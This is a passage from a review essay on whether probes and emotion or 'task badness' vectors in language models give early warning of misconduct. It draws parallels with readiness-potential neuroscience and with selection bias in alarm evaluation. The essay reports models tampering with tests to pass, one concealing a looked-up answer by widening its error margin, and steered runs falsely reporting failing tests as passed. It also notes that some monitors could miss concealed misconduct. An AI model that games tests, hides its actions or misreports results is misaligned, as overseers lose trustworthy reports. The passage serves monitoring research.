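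Peiris considers two explanations. The *functional emotions* account, which Sofroniew and colleagues favour, is that the model has internal states that work somewhat like emotions and drive its behaviour. The *situational context* account is that the model represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. In this account, emotion vectors capture some of these features because people describe situations in emotional language. An agent that has run out of options resembles the desperate characters in the model's training text, while one with a clear plan and the right tools resembles the confident characters, whatever the plan is.

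This would explain why desperation falls when the model finds a shortcut, since a path now exists, whether or not it is legitimate. It would also explain why "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, have the same effect, since both could place the model in a situation that calls for care. Peiris finds it especially telling that the "satisfied" vector rises on an incorrect proof, because nothing has been achieved. That example seems weaker than she suggests, because people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong, and a functional emotion could respond to apparent success just as easily.

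She also uses the steering results inconsistently. She argues that if desperation caused the cheating, increasing it should have made the text visibly desperate, but a cause of cheating need not also change the model's tone. Later she writes that desperation steering changed the style of the output but not the behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly the reverse: a large change in cheating and, in their example, no visible change in tone. She objects that the emotional account can be made to fit any result by adding a new emotion, but the situational account can be made to fit by adding a new situation, unless someone measures the situation independently.

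Peiris proposes ways to separate the accounts. The most direct is to check the emotion vectors in two episodes where Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. In one, the model accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up, submitted it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic reports that features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active, but gives no emotion readings for these episodes. If the emotion vectors were flat, a monitor built on them would miss this kind of misconduct. Peiris also suggests checking whether features for reward hacking become active before desperation rises in the failure transcripts. If they do, that would suggest desperation is a by-product of the situation, although there would still be evidence that adding desperation changes behaviour.

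### Tasks that are going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues come close to measuring the situation separately. They had three models write stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering corrupted data, with each task going well in some stories and badly in others. The instructions forbade emotional words and explicit statements of how the task was going, and none of the stories involved cheating. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for the good stories from the average for the bad ones, and called the resulting vector *task badness*. Activation along this vector rose as they told a model that its fix had failed more times, levelling off at around ten failures, but did not rise when they increased the number of seconds the test took.

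They then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by tampering, and compared 48 runs that cheated with 48 that did not. In the cheating runs, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the hidden state's length over the ten turns before the first edit to a test file, compared with a rise of 0.2 points over the matching turns in the honest runs. The groups separated about five turns before the edit, and after cheating the signal fell almost to its level in solvable tasks. Of these studies, this one gives the best evidence that a state can build up before misconduct in unsteered runs.

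The size of the rise separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.77. But an alarm set at the level at which the other runs cheated would also have gone off in 73% of the honest runs, which reached that level at some point. The researchers recommend that monitors track the rise within a run instead, but they measured the rise by looking back from the first edit, and the timing of that edit can't be known in advance during a live run.

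Steering again had a large effect. On a task where the unsteered model cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting task badness at a strength of 0.25 cut the rate to 39%. Subtracting desperation cut it to 64%, and a random vector made no difference. At 0.5 cheating disappeared, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. The cheating may have stopped partly because the model could no longer register failure. The researchers note that the steering strengths that had an effect were about ten times the natural rise, so the natural state probably accounts for only part of ordinary cheating.

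Task badness performed better than desperation, but this does not clearly favour Peiris's situational account. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the task-badness vector into a part that 53 emotion vectors could reproduce and a remainder that they could not. With both scaled to equal length, subtracting the emotional part lowered cheating to 33%, compared with 70% for the remainder. The emotional part also separated cheating from honest runs slightly better (AUC 0.80 against 0.75). The remainder may contain material unrelated to how the task is going, which would weaken it. Still, whatever drives cheating in this model does not lie mainly outside what emotion vectors can detect.

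The other two models provide weaker evidence for early warning. In Gemma-4-31B, the signal rose before cheating on the impossible coding tasks, but the difference was smaller. On a business task where the model could copy a competitor's work, the groups differed only at the moment of cheating, and steering had no effect. The researchers suspect that Gemma did not regard the copying as forbidden, because the instructions were ambiguous.

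In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was equally high in runs that cheated and runs that failed honestly, so it could indicate that a run was in trouble but not whether the model would cheat or fail honestly. Subtracting it still reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% on programming problems where the model could call a forbidden function that returned the answer, so the state appears to promote cheating in that model.

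## The view from brain research that selection can create precursors

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues could judge how specific their signal was because they had honest runs to compare with the cheating ones. Researchers who study voluntary movement mostly lacked such a comparison for decades. They recorded people's brain activity, kept only the few seconds before each movement, and found that activity built up during those seconds. Many took this build-up to be the brain's decision to move. Others now argue that it looks like a decision largely because the analysis included only moments that ended in a movement.

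### A voltage that builds up before a movement

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke asked people to make abrupt movements at times they chose, and recorded their brains' electrical activity with scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG). A single recording shows little, because the voltage related to the movement is about ten times weaker than the noise. They therefore aligned many recordings to the start of the movement and averaged the voltage leading up to it. Most of the noise cancelled out, leaving a slow drift towards negative voltage that began a second or more before the movement. Kornhuber and Deecke called this drift the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential, and took it as a sign of planning and preparation.

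*Time of conscious intention to act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) examines when people become aware of wanting to move. Five participants watched a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds and flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first wanted to move. The researchers averaged the EEG over each series of 40 movements. In series where participants reported no planning ahead, the readiness potential began an average of about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish to move.

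Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. Many neuroscientists went further and inferred that people lack free will, according to a review by Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021), *What Is the Readiness Potential?*

Libet's equipment stored two seconds of EEG around each movement and used the electrical activity of a forearm muscle to mark time zero. Participants sometimes felt an urge to move but did not act on it. Those urges produced no muscle activity to mark time zero, so the EEG around them was left out of the average.

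The neurophysiologist John Eccles suggested another reading in 1985. The voltage of the cortex drifts slowly up and down. If people are somewhat more likely to move while it drifts in one direction, the recordings made just before their movements will mostly contain drifts in that direction. Averaging those recordings will then show a build-up, even if the brain had not committed to moving when the build-up began.

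### An accumulator with a threshold

*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) turned a similar idea into a mathematical model. It builds on the *accumulator*, which psychologists use to explain decisions about what a person sees. Evidence adds to a running total, and the person answers when the total reaches a threshold. Libet's participants had no evidence to add up, because they were told to move spontaneously. Schurger and colleagues proposed that the brain uses the same mechanism anyway, and that random fluctuations largely determine when the total reaches the threshold.

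The total, x, starts each trial at zero. In each short time step Δt it changes by

Δx = I·Δt − k·x·Δt + c·ξ·√Δt

- *Input* (I) is constant and pushes the total upwards. It represents the general demand to make a movement at some point in the trial.
- *Leak* (k) drains the total in proportion to its current size, so a high total loses more than a low one.
- *Noise* (ξ) is a fresh random number at every step, as often negative as positive, and c sets its strength. The square root keeps the amount of noise per second the same however finely the model divides time.
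- *Threshold* (β) is the level at which the model decides to move. The movement itself follows within about 150 milliseconds.

Without noise, the total would climb more and more slowly and level off at I/k, where the leak cancels the input. With the values Schurger and colleagues chose, this level is below the threshold, so the total can cross only when noise pushes it up. Each value of x is the previous value plus a small change, so values close together in time are similar. This property, called *autocorrelation*, makes the total wander slowly.

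A coin-tossing game shows what happens when a researcher averages backwards from the crossing. A player gains a point for heads, loses one for tails, and stops on reaching ten. If many games are lined up at their final toss, the average score climbs towards ten in the tosses before it, although the coin is fair. The last two tosses are heads in every game, because the player can only reach ten by going from eight to nine to ten. But two heads in a row also come up about a quarter of the time earlier in the game, and the game usually continues.

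The accumulator behaves the same way. At the crossing, every trial has the same total. Just before it, every trial is slightly below the threshold, and further back the totals scatter around their usual level. The individual paths are jagged, but their average is a smooth curve that steepens towards the end. The curve does not mark a moment when anything changed. Libet's comparison needed a point where the curve begins, but Schurger and colleagues point out in the later review that a curve of this shape fades gradually into the past, so there is no principled way to say where it begins.

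To test the model, Schurger and colleagues had participants perform Libet's task rather than Kornhuber and Deecke's version, which required people to pause for 15 to about 25 seconds and so to estimate time. They chose the input, leak and threshold that best reproduced how long participants waited before moving. With the same values, the average simulated path closely matched the readiness potential of 14 participants from 3 to 0.15 seconds before the movement (r² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match).

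They also tested moments that the participants had not chosen. In a second version of the task, a click sometimes sounded at an unpredictable time, and the participant had to press a button at once. If the total wanders constantly, some clicks will come when it is already near the threshold, and those responses should be fast. As predicted, the EEG voltage during the half-second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. Participants could not foresee the click, so this difference could not be preparation for it. The difference could still be preparation for a voluntary movement that the click interrupted, so the experiment does not rule out an early decision.

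### Comparing a button press with waiting

The dispute now has two positions. On the *early-decision account*, the brain commits to moving when the readiness potential begins. On the *late-decision account*, it commits shortly before the movement, and the earlier activity only makes a movement more likely. In the review, Schurger and colleagues write that the surest way to show that the readiness potential causes movement would be to detect it in single trials and find it only before movements. Attempts to predict movements from EEG in real time had done only modestly better than chance.

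Jeay-Bizot and colleagues (2026), in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, made the missing comparison. Their participants watched a slideshow of nature photographs, each preceded by the word "manual" or "automatic". On manual trials, participants looked at the photograph for at least three seconds or so, without counting, and then pressed a button whenever they wanted the next one. On automatic trials, the photograph changed by itself after a delay drawn at random from that person's waiting times. Both kinds of trial therefore ended in an expected slide change after similar delays, but only the manual trials ended in a movement.

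The analysis covered 15 people, who each completed between 350 and 1,400 trials. The researchers first averaged the EEG from an electrode over the left motor cortex in the traditional way, aligning trials to the button press. They then trained a classifier to tell manual from automatic trials, using half a second of EEG from 23 electrodes. They moved this window towards the slide change in steps of 0.02 seconds and trained a new classifier at each position, always comparing windows at the same distance from the change. The table shows how long before the slide change each signal began, judged in three standard ways.

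| How the onset was judged | Average EEG, manual | Average EEG, automatic | Classifier, manual against automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last time the curve left its baseline | 1.13 s | 1.01 s | 0.44 s |
| Point enclosing 90% of the area under the curve, counting back from the change | 0.77 s | – | 0.34 s |
| Statistical test against the baseline | 0.53 s | 0.22 s | 0.10 s |

The average showed the familiar early build-up before a press. A weaker build-up also appeared before automatic changes, when participants had no movement to decide on, probably because they were expecting the next picture. The classifier stayed close to chance until about 0.1 seconds before the press and reached an AUC of 0.87 just after it. A few participants accounted for much of the earlier rise in the classifier's average. For the median participant, the AUC did not stay reliably above 0.5 until 0.02 seconds after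 the press.

Jeay-Bizot and colleagues conclude that something that reliably precedes an event does not necessarily predict it well. They compare the readiness potential to the weight that people gain before going on a diet. The gain may well influence the decision to diet, but it does not show when the person decided.

The researchers got similar results with a neural-network classifier, with three more participants who did a task closer to Libet's, and with earlier recordings from three people in France. They had used the French recordings to choose their method of analysis. Before the press, a simple classifier given only the slope of the voltage did about as well as the full classifier. If the slow build-up had contained a clear sign of the coming movement, the simple classifier should have detected it.

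### The wrong kind of baseline

Previous studies had reported much earlier predictions, and Jeay-Bizot and colleagues could reproduce them by changing the comparison. Using the same recordings and type of classifier, they took only the manual trials and trained the classifier to distinguish each window from one between 3 and 2.5 seconds before the press in the same trials. Prediction then seemed possible about one second earlier than in the matched comparison by one measure, and about two seconds earlier by another.

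This classifier can succeed by detecting anything that changes between the start and the end of a trial, including growing anticipation or a slow drift in the signal. To show that it needs no sign of a decision, the researchers applied it to two sets of simulated data, one from the accumulator and one of *pink noise*, a random signal dominated by slow fluctuations. In both, the classifier's performance rose well before time zero, even though nothing happens at time zero in the pink noise. The researchers attribute this to autocorrelation. In a slowly wandering signal, values further apart in time tend to differ more.

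They also ran the matched comparison on the simulated data, and it stayed at chance. That result is weaker evidence, because the researchers had divided one set of simulated trials into "manual" and "automatic" at random. Both groups therefore ended in a threshold crossing, and no classifier could have separated them. A more demanding test would compare crossings with moments when the accumulator had not yet reached the threshold. A classifier with a clear reading of the accumulator should beat chance some time before the crossing, because a total near the threshold makes a crossing soon more likely. The late-decision account therefore predicts some early information too. If real EEG shows almost none, noise in the recordings may be hiding it.

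### What a failure to classify can show

One of the preprint's two reviewers for the journal eLife makes a related criticism. The main claim depends on there being no difference between the conditions earlier than 0.1 seconds before the press, and failing to find a difference among 15 people does not establish that none exists. The reviewer notes that the classifier's curve is already slightly above chance before that point, and that the averages for the two conditions visibly separate about half a second before the press. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues reply in the paper that their classifier performs extremely well around the press and detects slow changes when they give it the earlier window as a baseline. The reviewer answers that a method can detect large effects and still miss small ones.

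The reviewer also suspects that the EEG processing added noise. The paper describes a reference setting that this type of equipment normally applies only to the display. It also describes reducing the sampling rate from 2,048 to 500 readings per second, which can introduce distortions. Correcting both steps might reveal weaker signals.

The reviewer also objects to the half-second windows. A score plotted at 0.1 seconds before the press comes from EEG between 0.6 and 0.1 seconds before it, so the classifier might be relying on earlier activity. This seems less serious than the problem of noise. The window that ended a tenth of a second sooner contained most of the same EEG, but the classifier had little success with it. The last tenth of a second therefore probably made the difference, even if only in combination with the earlier EEG.

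The second reviewer considers the study a solid confirmation of what earlier work had suggested, but notes that the two conditions differ in whether a movement occurs, so the results may explain movement better than the intention to move. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues argue that any such mismatch can only make the conditions easier to tell apart, which would strengthen their negative result. But if expecting a new picture produces a build-up that resembles preparation for a movement, as the automatic trials hint, the resemblance could hide a real difference. In May 2026, after these reviews, eLife still listed the preprint as "not revised".

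Evidence from another kind of experiment also favours late commitment. Schurger and colleagues cite an estimate that people can cancel a self-initiated movement until about 200 milliseconds before it. If so, the movement is not yet inevitable when activity starts a second ahead of it.

### How much of the accumulator is random

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, object that accounts of the accumulator model dwell on the noise and neglect the constant input, which they call the *imperative*. Schurger and colleagues had described the input as bringing the total near the threshold, where it stays until noise carries it across. When Bogler and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials with the published values, the total crossed the threshold within five seconds in 52.7% of them, while the average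 was still climbing towards its plateau. In slow trials, the total often fell back far below the threshold before crossing it.

They also totaled what each source had contributed by the time of the crossing. The constant input had supplied 0.7 units on average, more than twice the threshold of 0.298, because much of it leaked away. The noise had contributed about zero on average and a negative amount in many trials. Bogler and colleagues compare the constant input to a strong person leaning on a stuck door and the noise to a weak person rattling it. Both are needed to open the door, but the strong person does most of the pushing.

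In a later version of the model, the total would cross the threshold even without noise. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replaced the independent random numbers with noise that is correlated over time. With an input of 0.1, a leak of 0.6 and no noise, the total would level off at 0.1/0.6, or about 0.167, which is above this version's threshold of 0.1256.

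The noise still matters for timing. The input is the same in every trial, so within the model only the noise can explain why a person moves after four seconds in one trial and twelve in another. Bogler and colleagues accept this, but their stronger argument is that a model without any noise during the trial also fits the data. In the *linear ballistic accumulator*, the brain draws a starting level and a rate of increase at random when the trial begins. The level then rises in a straight line to the threshold, so the time of the movement is fixed from the start. This model produces realistic waiting times and, when trials are aligned at the threshold crossing and averaged, a preceding curve much like the readiness potential. It also predicts faster responses to a click when the voltage is more negative.

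The shape of the average therefore does not show whether a decision came early or late. Bogler and colleagues add that nobody has measured the supposed fluctuations directly in single trials, and they consider the question open. Eccles was right that selection can produce a build-up without an early decision, but showing that it could have produced a particular curve does not prove that it did. *Probing for intentions* (2025) describes the role of the readiness potential in starting movements as contested.

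### Lever pulls predicted seconds ahead

The best evidence for early prediction comes from mice. Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, trained six thirsty mice to pull a lever for water whenever they liked, without a cue. They recorded activity across the surface of the cortex with a fluorescent calcium marker, which shows where neurons are active. This gives a much more detailed view than human scalp electrodes, and each mouse made hundreds to thousands of pulls over weeks or months. A classifier could predict pulls three to five seconds ahead, and sometimes earlier.

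Mitelut and colleagues compared the activity before a pull with a baseline of randomly chosen segments centred at least three seconds away from any pull, rather than with a fixed earlier window. This avoids part of the problem with the traditional comparison, because the random segments lie at varying distances from a movement. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues still object that the segments come from recordings that contain the movement, so they do not provide an independent condition without movement.

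The mice often pulled the lever several times in succession, so the activity before one pull could contain traces of the previous one. When Mitelut and colleagues kept only pulls that followed at least 15 seconds without one, the earliest point at which a pull could be predicted fell to an average of between 1.6 and 3.1 seconds beforehand, depending on the mouse. Part of the drop may have come from having to pool recordings made days or weeks apart. Smoothing the signals, using only past activity, brought the figures back up to between 3 and 7 seconds. Body movements that occurred well apart from lever pulls and from other movements could not be predicted until almost the moment they happened.

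So the classifier may have detected the circumstances surrounding a rewarded pull. For example, the mice tended to move less before pulling, and a period of stillness or growing thirst could make a pull more likely without determining exactly when it would happen. Mitelut and colleagues also found that pulls clustered at particular phases of slow waves in cortical activity, while random segments did not. They see this as evidence of structure beyond random activity, but it is also consistent with Eccles's suggestion that slow fluctuations make movement more likely at some moments than others. The experiment does show that useful information can be present seconds before a pull, which the human EEG did not reveal. This is a reason not to treat the near-chance results from 15 people as proof that the brain contains no early signal.

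### What applies to language models

The same errors of selection and comparison can occur with probes. The engineer who averaged a probe's score over the 100 deletion runs made the same omission as Libet, whose average left out the urges that people did not act on. A probe trained to separate the tokens just before the deletion from earlier tokens in the same runs has the same weakness as the early-window classifier. The honest runs that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used for comparison are closer to the automatic slides.

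The accumulator itself applies less well to language models, because it assumes a quantity that drifts slowly and triggers an action at a fixed level, and a language model may not contain one. A single sampled word, such as "Wait", can abruptly change the next hidden state. If such jumps come at different distances from the outcome, their average will also look like a gradual ramp. Schurger and colleagues mention the same possibility for the readiness potential, where noise makes it hard to check, but in a language model a researcher can look at the curve for each run.

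A language model's hidden states have no measurement noise, because the researcher records the exact numbers the model computes. Noise therefore can't explain a failure to find a signal, although the researcher may be probing for the wrong pattern. Exact readings also reveal faint tendencies that EEG would miss. If researchers could read an accumulator's total exactly, they could tell that a threshold crossing was becoming more likely well before it happened, even though it might still not happen for a long time. Early prediction of an outcome is therefore weaker evidence of commitment in a language model than it would be in a noisy brain recording.

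Researchers can return a language model to an earlier state and run it again, which brain scientists cannot do with a person. Bogler and colleagues observe that the late-decision account depends on whether the brain's fluctuations are truly random or only look random, and that this may be very hard to establish. In a language model, chance enters through sampling, which the researcher controls. With the greedy decoding that Zhang and colleagues used, a run resembles the ballistic accumulator, because the prompt fixes everything that follows. With random sampling, the engineer who sees a probe's score climb before a deletion can return to that point and generate a hundred continuations from the same prefix. If the agent keeps the file in sixty of them, the deletion was not yet settled when the score rose.

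## What selecting runs by their outcome does to an average

If the agent deletes the file in 40 of 100 continuations from a prefix, the chance of deletion from that prefix is about 40%. Every prefix has such a chance, even if nobody resamples to estimate it. Let pₜ be the chance that a run ends in the outcome, given its first t tokens. The average of pₜ over all runs is the base rate, P. We can use pₜ and P to work out how an average changes when a researcher keeps only the runs with the outcome. The derivations below are elementary probability, not findings about any particular model, and the figures for the coding agent are invented for illustration.

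### Where the difference comes from

Let hₜ be the hidden state at token t, or a single number computed from it, such as a probe's score. Selecting runs by their outcome changes how often each prefix appears in the data. With a base rate of 1%, a prefix that leads to a deletion 40% of the time is 40 times as common among the deletion runs as among all runs. In general, selection multiplies the frequency of each prefix by pₜ/P. The average of hₜ over the selected runs is therefore the average of hₜ × pₜ over all runs, divided by P. Subtracting the ordinary average of hₜ gives

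E[hₜ | outcome] − E[hₜ] = Cov(hₜ, pₜ) / P

Here E stands for an average, and Cov(hₜ, pₜ) is E[hₜ pₜ] − E[hₜ] × E[pₜ]. The covariance is positive if hₜ tends to be higher at prefixes from which the outcome is more likely.

A hidden state depends only on the prefix, so what happens later in a run cannot affect the comparison. The average over selected runs can differ from the average over all runs only if some prefixes are more likely than others to lead to the selected outcome. Those prefixes often differ because their prompts do.

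Suppose the engineer's signal is 1 when the user has asked the agent to free disk space and 0 otherwise. It is 1 in 2,070 of the 10,000 runs, and 90 of those runs end in a deletion. The other 7,930 runs contain the remaining 10 deletions. The signal averages 0.207 over all runs and 0.9 over the deletion runs, a gap of about 0.69. The formula gives the same gap. The chance of a deletion after a disk-space request is 90/2,070, or about 0.0435, so the covariance is 0.207 × (0.0435 − 0.01), or about 0.0069. Dividing by the overall deletion rate of 0.01 gives 0.69. The gap exists before the agent has written any tokens, and more than 95% of the runs with a high signal end without a deletion.

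*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that probes can predict several behaviours before a model generates any output, including whether it will decline to answer and whether it will break a required format. At that point, these probes too can only tell one prompt from another. That may be enough for an early warning system, since an operator may want to know which requests tend to go wrong.

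Comparing runs with the outcome to runs without it gives a larger gap, Cov(hₜ, pₜ) / (P(1 − P)), with the same covariance in the numerator. The steering vector in *Therefore I am. I Think* is this kind of gap, measured just before the reasoning begins, so it points towards whatever distinguishes prompts that usually lead to a tool call from prompts that usually don't.

### A smooth ramp made of sudden jumps

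As a run continues, each sampled token can raise or lower pₜ, but the expected change is zero. If the chance of a deletion is 40% and the next token has an even chance of raising it to 70%, the other possible tokens must lower it to 10% on average, or the 40% would have been wrong. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general rule that, before new evidence arrives, the expected value of the updated probability equals the current one. Mathematicians call a process with this property a *martingale*. Here pₜ is the belief of an ideal observer who has read the prefix and knows the model's probabilities exactly. The average of pₜ over all runs stays at P from the first token to the last.

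Over the selected runs, the average behaves differently. Putting pₜ itself in place of hₜ turns the covariance into a variance:

E[pₜ | outcome] = P + Var(pₜ) / P

*Repeated Coordination with Private Learning* (2018) proves an equivalent formula, the average of the squared probability divided by the average probability. Because variance is never negative, the selected average is never below the base rate. The selected average also cannot fall as t grows, because each new token changes pₜ by an amount that averages zero whatever came before, and such changes cannot reduce the variance.

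The average of pₜ over the selected runs can rise gradually even when pₜ changes only once in each run. Suppose every run has 100 tokens and pₜ starts at 0.1. In each run, one token settles the outcome, moving pₜ to 1 with probability 0.1 and to 0 otherwise. This token is equally likely to be at any of the 100 positions, and pₜ does not change anywhere else. After t tokens, a share t/100 of the selected runs have jumped to 1 and the rest are still at 0.1, so their average is 0.1 + 0.9t/100.

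| Tokens written | Selected runs already settled | Average pₜ, selected runs | Average pₜ, other runs | Average pₜ, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 25% | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.1 |
| 75 | 75% | 0.775 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.1 |

The selected average is a straight ramp, although no run contains a gradual change. Halfway through, it is 0.55, a value pₜ never takes in any run. A researcher who saw only the ramp might conclude that the model moves gradually towards the outcome as it writes. Adding the other runs to the plot would not correct this impression, because their average declines just as smoothly. The researcher would have to look at the runs one by one.

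Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, describe the same effect with two people. Alice does not know whether an event is true and will update her probability when a signal arrives, while Carroll already knows that it is true. Before the signal, Alice expects her probability to stay the same on average, but Carroll expects it to rise. An engineer who has collected only deletion runs is in Carroll's position. Hart and Rinott prove that high values of Alice's updated probability are more likely from Carroll's point of view than from Alice's, and low values are less likely. Their companion paper, also called *Posterior Probabilities* (2022), shows that from Carroll's point of view the average rises or stays the same as more evidence arrives.

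They also warn that the average can fall if a researcher selects runs by a narrower outcome than the one being plotted. In their example, adapted here to the agent, a third of runs delete nothing, a third delete a temporary file and a third delete a whole directory. A certain phrase appears in 3/8, 3/4 and 1/2 of the runs in these groups, respectively. The chance of some deletion starts at 66.7%, then becomes 76.9% if the phrase appears and 54.5% if it doesn't. Over the runs that delete a directory, this chance averages 65.7%, slightly less than at the start. The average is therefore guaranteed to rise only if the researcher selects all runs with the outcome that pₜ refers to, or a random sample of them.

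Real curves can look like the artificial example with a single decisive token. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) estimated the chances of each answer throughout the reasoning of two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. The chances mostly stayed flat or drifted slowly, then changed sharply at a few *forking points*, sometimes after a single token. This supports the idea that a smooth average can hide sudden jumps. However, the study followed runs produced by greedy decoding, and the martingale rule requires random draws, so the average of these curves need not stay level. The responses were also fairly short, and Bigelow and colleagues don't know whether the pattern holds for longer tasks or larger models.

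Neuroscientists have argued for years whether ramps in averaged brain recordings come from steps in individual trials. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, researchers tried to settle the question for dopamine signals before an animal's first lick. Their statistical models classified about half the trials as ramps and half as steps, but other evidence led the researchers to favour ramps.

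### False warnings in simulated populations

Ecologists have faced the same problem when looking for early signs that a lake, a fishery or a climate system is about to collapse. In theory, a system approaching a tipping point recovers more and more slowly from disturbances, so its fluctuations should grow (rising variance) and each measurement should become more like the one before (rising autocorrelation). Researchers tested both signs on historical records of systems that had changed suddenly.

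In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated a population that could collapse only by chance. It normally returned to a healthy size, but if random deaths pushed it below a threshold, it died out. The environment never changed, so there was no approaching tipping point. They took 266 simulations that collapsed and analysed a period before each collapse, ending each period while the population was still above the threshold. Both warning signs were more likely to increase in these periods than in the simulations as a whole.

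Selecting threshold crossings also selects for an unusual streak just before each one, as in the coin-tossing game. Here the streak consists of losses, and it raises both the variance and the autocorrelation.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that the collapse of all these populations does not make the warnings correct. When the forecast would have been made, each population was still being pulled back towards its healthy size and was unlikely to collapse. The signs still have some value, since a population closer to the threshold is in more danger than one further away, but it is a mistake to infer from them that the environment is deteriorating. Similarly, a probe's score might rise in deletion runs because a few unlucky tokens made a deletion more likely. The risk would really have increased, but the rise would not be evidence that the model had held a plan from the start.

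A follow-up paper, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), found that any large chance deviation can produce the same misleading pattern, even if no collapse follows. A researcher who picks transcripts because a signal reached an extreme value should therefore expect a build-up before the peak.

They describe two ways to reduce the problem. The first is to fit an explicit model of a system approaching a tipping point, rather than looking for any increase in variance. This gave no false warnings in their 266 simulated collapses, although they caution that it is not immune to the bias. The second is to repeat the experiment and keep every repetition, including those in which nothing happens. Repeating an experiment is difficult with a lake but fairly easy with a language model.

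### From deletion runs to a working alarm

The prosecutor's fallacy in the paper's title refers to a 1968 California criminal case. An expert witness had calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched it, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Even if any one innocent person is very unlikely to match, a large population may include several innocent people who do.

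The engineer's alarm has the same problem. Suppose, as before, that the signal is high in 90 of the 100 deletion runs and in 1,980 of the 9,900 others. The alarm's *hit rate* is then 90% and its *false-alarm rate* is 20%. If the engineer evaluates it on all the runs, only 90 of 2,070 alarms are right. If the engineer keeps the 100 deletion runs and draws 100 of the others at random, about 20 of those set off the alarm, so about 90 of 110 alarms are right.

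| Runs used | Alarms among deletions | Alarms among other runs | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 90 of 100 | 1,980 of 9,900 | 4.3% |
| Balanced sample | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 82% |

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are right. The alarm is the same in both rows, but the balanced sample leaves out most of the harmless runs that would set it off. For half of the alarms to be right in normal use, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.9%. An alarm with 4.3% precision could still be useful if responding to it takes little effort. Asking the user to confirm before continuing in those 2,070 runs would give the company a chance to prevent 90 of the 100 deletions, but shutting down the agent every time would be much harder to justify.

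Epidemiologists call this *case-control* sampling because it collects cases, which have the outcome, separately from controls, which don't. The hit rate uses only deletion runs and the false-alarm rate uses only the others, so changing the ratio between the groups affects neither. It doesn't affect the AUC either, because the AUC compares one randomly chosen run from each group. For this alarm, the AUC is 0.85 whether the engineer uses all the runs or the balanced sample, though the smaller sample makes the estimate less certain.

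*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), also by Boettiger and Hastings, recommends plotting the trade-off between missed events and false alarms across all thresholds. This plot is called an ROC curve, and the area beneath it is the AUC. The curve doesn't depend on the base rate, so researchers can use it to compare signals measured at different base rates. For the same reason, an operator can't learn from it what share of alarms will be right.

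Predicted probabilities also need correcting. The odds of a deletion are 1 to 1 in the balanced sample but 1 to 99 in normal use. A prediction of 90% from a probe trained on the balanced sample means odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 99 gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. For a linear probe, this is the same as subtracting log 99, about 4.6, from its constant b. This does not change the ranking of the runs. The correction assumes that the probe's probabilities were accurate in the balanced sample and that the engineer knows the real base rate.

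All of this depends on drawing the controls at random from the runs without a deletion. To get cleaner labels, researchers sometimes drop ambiguous controls, such as runs in which the agent drafted a delete command and then withdrew it. These are likely to be the harmless runs that most resemble deletions. Suppose half of the 1,980 false alarms come from such runs and the engineer discards those runs. The false-alarm rate falls to 990 of 8,910, or 11%, and the AUC rises from 0.85 to 0.89, but the alarm is no better, because in use it will still sound in runs like those the engineer discarded.

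### Choosing and testing on the same runs

So far the signal has been fixed in advance, but researchers often also use the outcomes to choose it, by searching thousands of features for those that differ most between runs with and without the outcome. If they then measure the difference in the same runs, the result will be too large, because the search favours features that differed more in those runs partly by chance. Neuroscientists call this *circular analysis* or "double dipping".

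In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) showed how large the error can be. They used brain scans of people who looked at pictures and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They selected voxels (small volumes of the brain) whose activity differed between conditions, using all the scans, before dividing the scans into a training set and a test set. A classifier appeared to identify both the type of object and the judgement with more than 90% accuracy. When they replaced the scans with random numbers, the classifier appeared just as accurate.

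The researchers had split the data into training and test sets too late, after using the test scans to help select the voxels. When they selected voxels without the test scans, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, they could still identify the type of object about 75% of the time, which was less often than the circular procedure had suggested. They could not identify the judgement at all, so the earlier result for it was entirely an artifact of that procedure.

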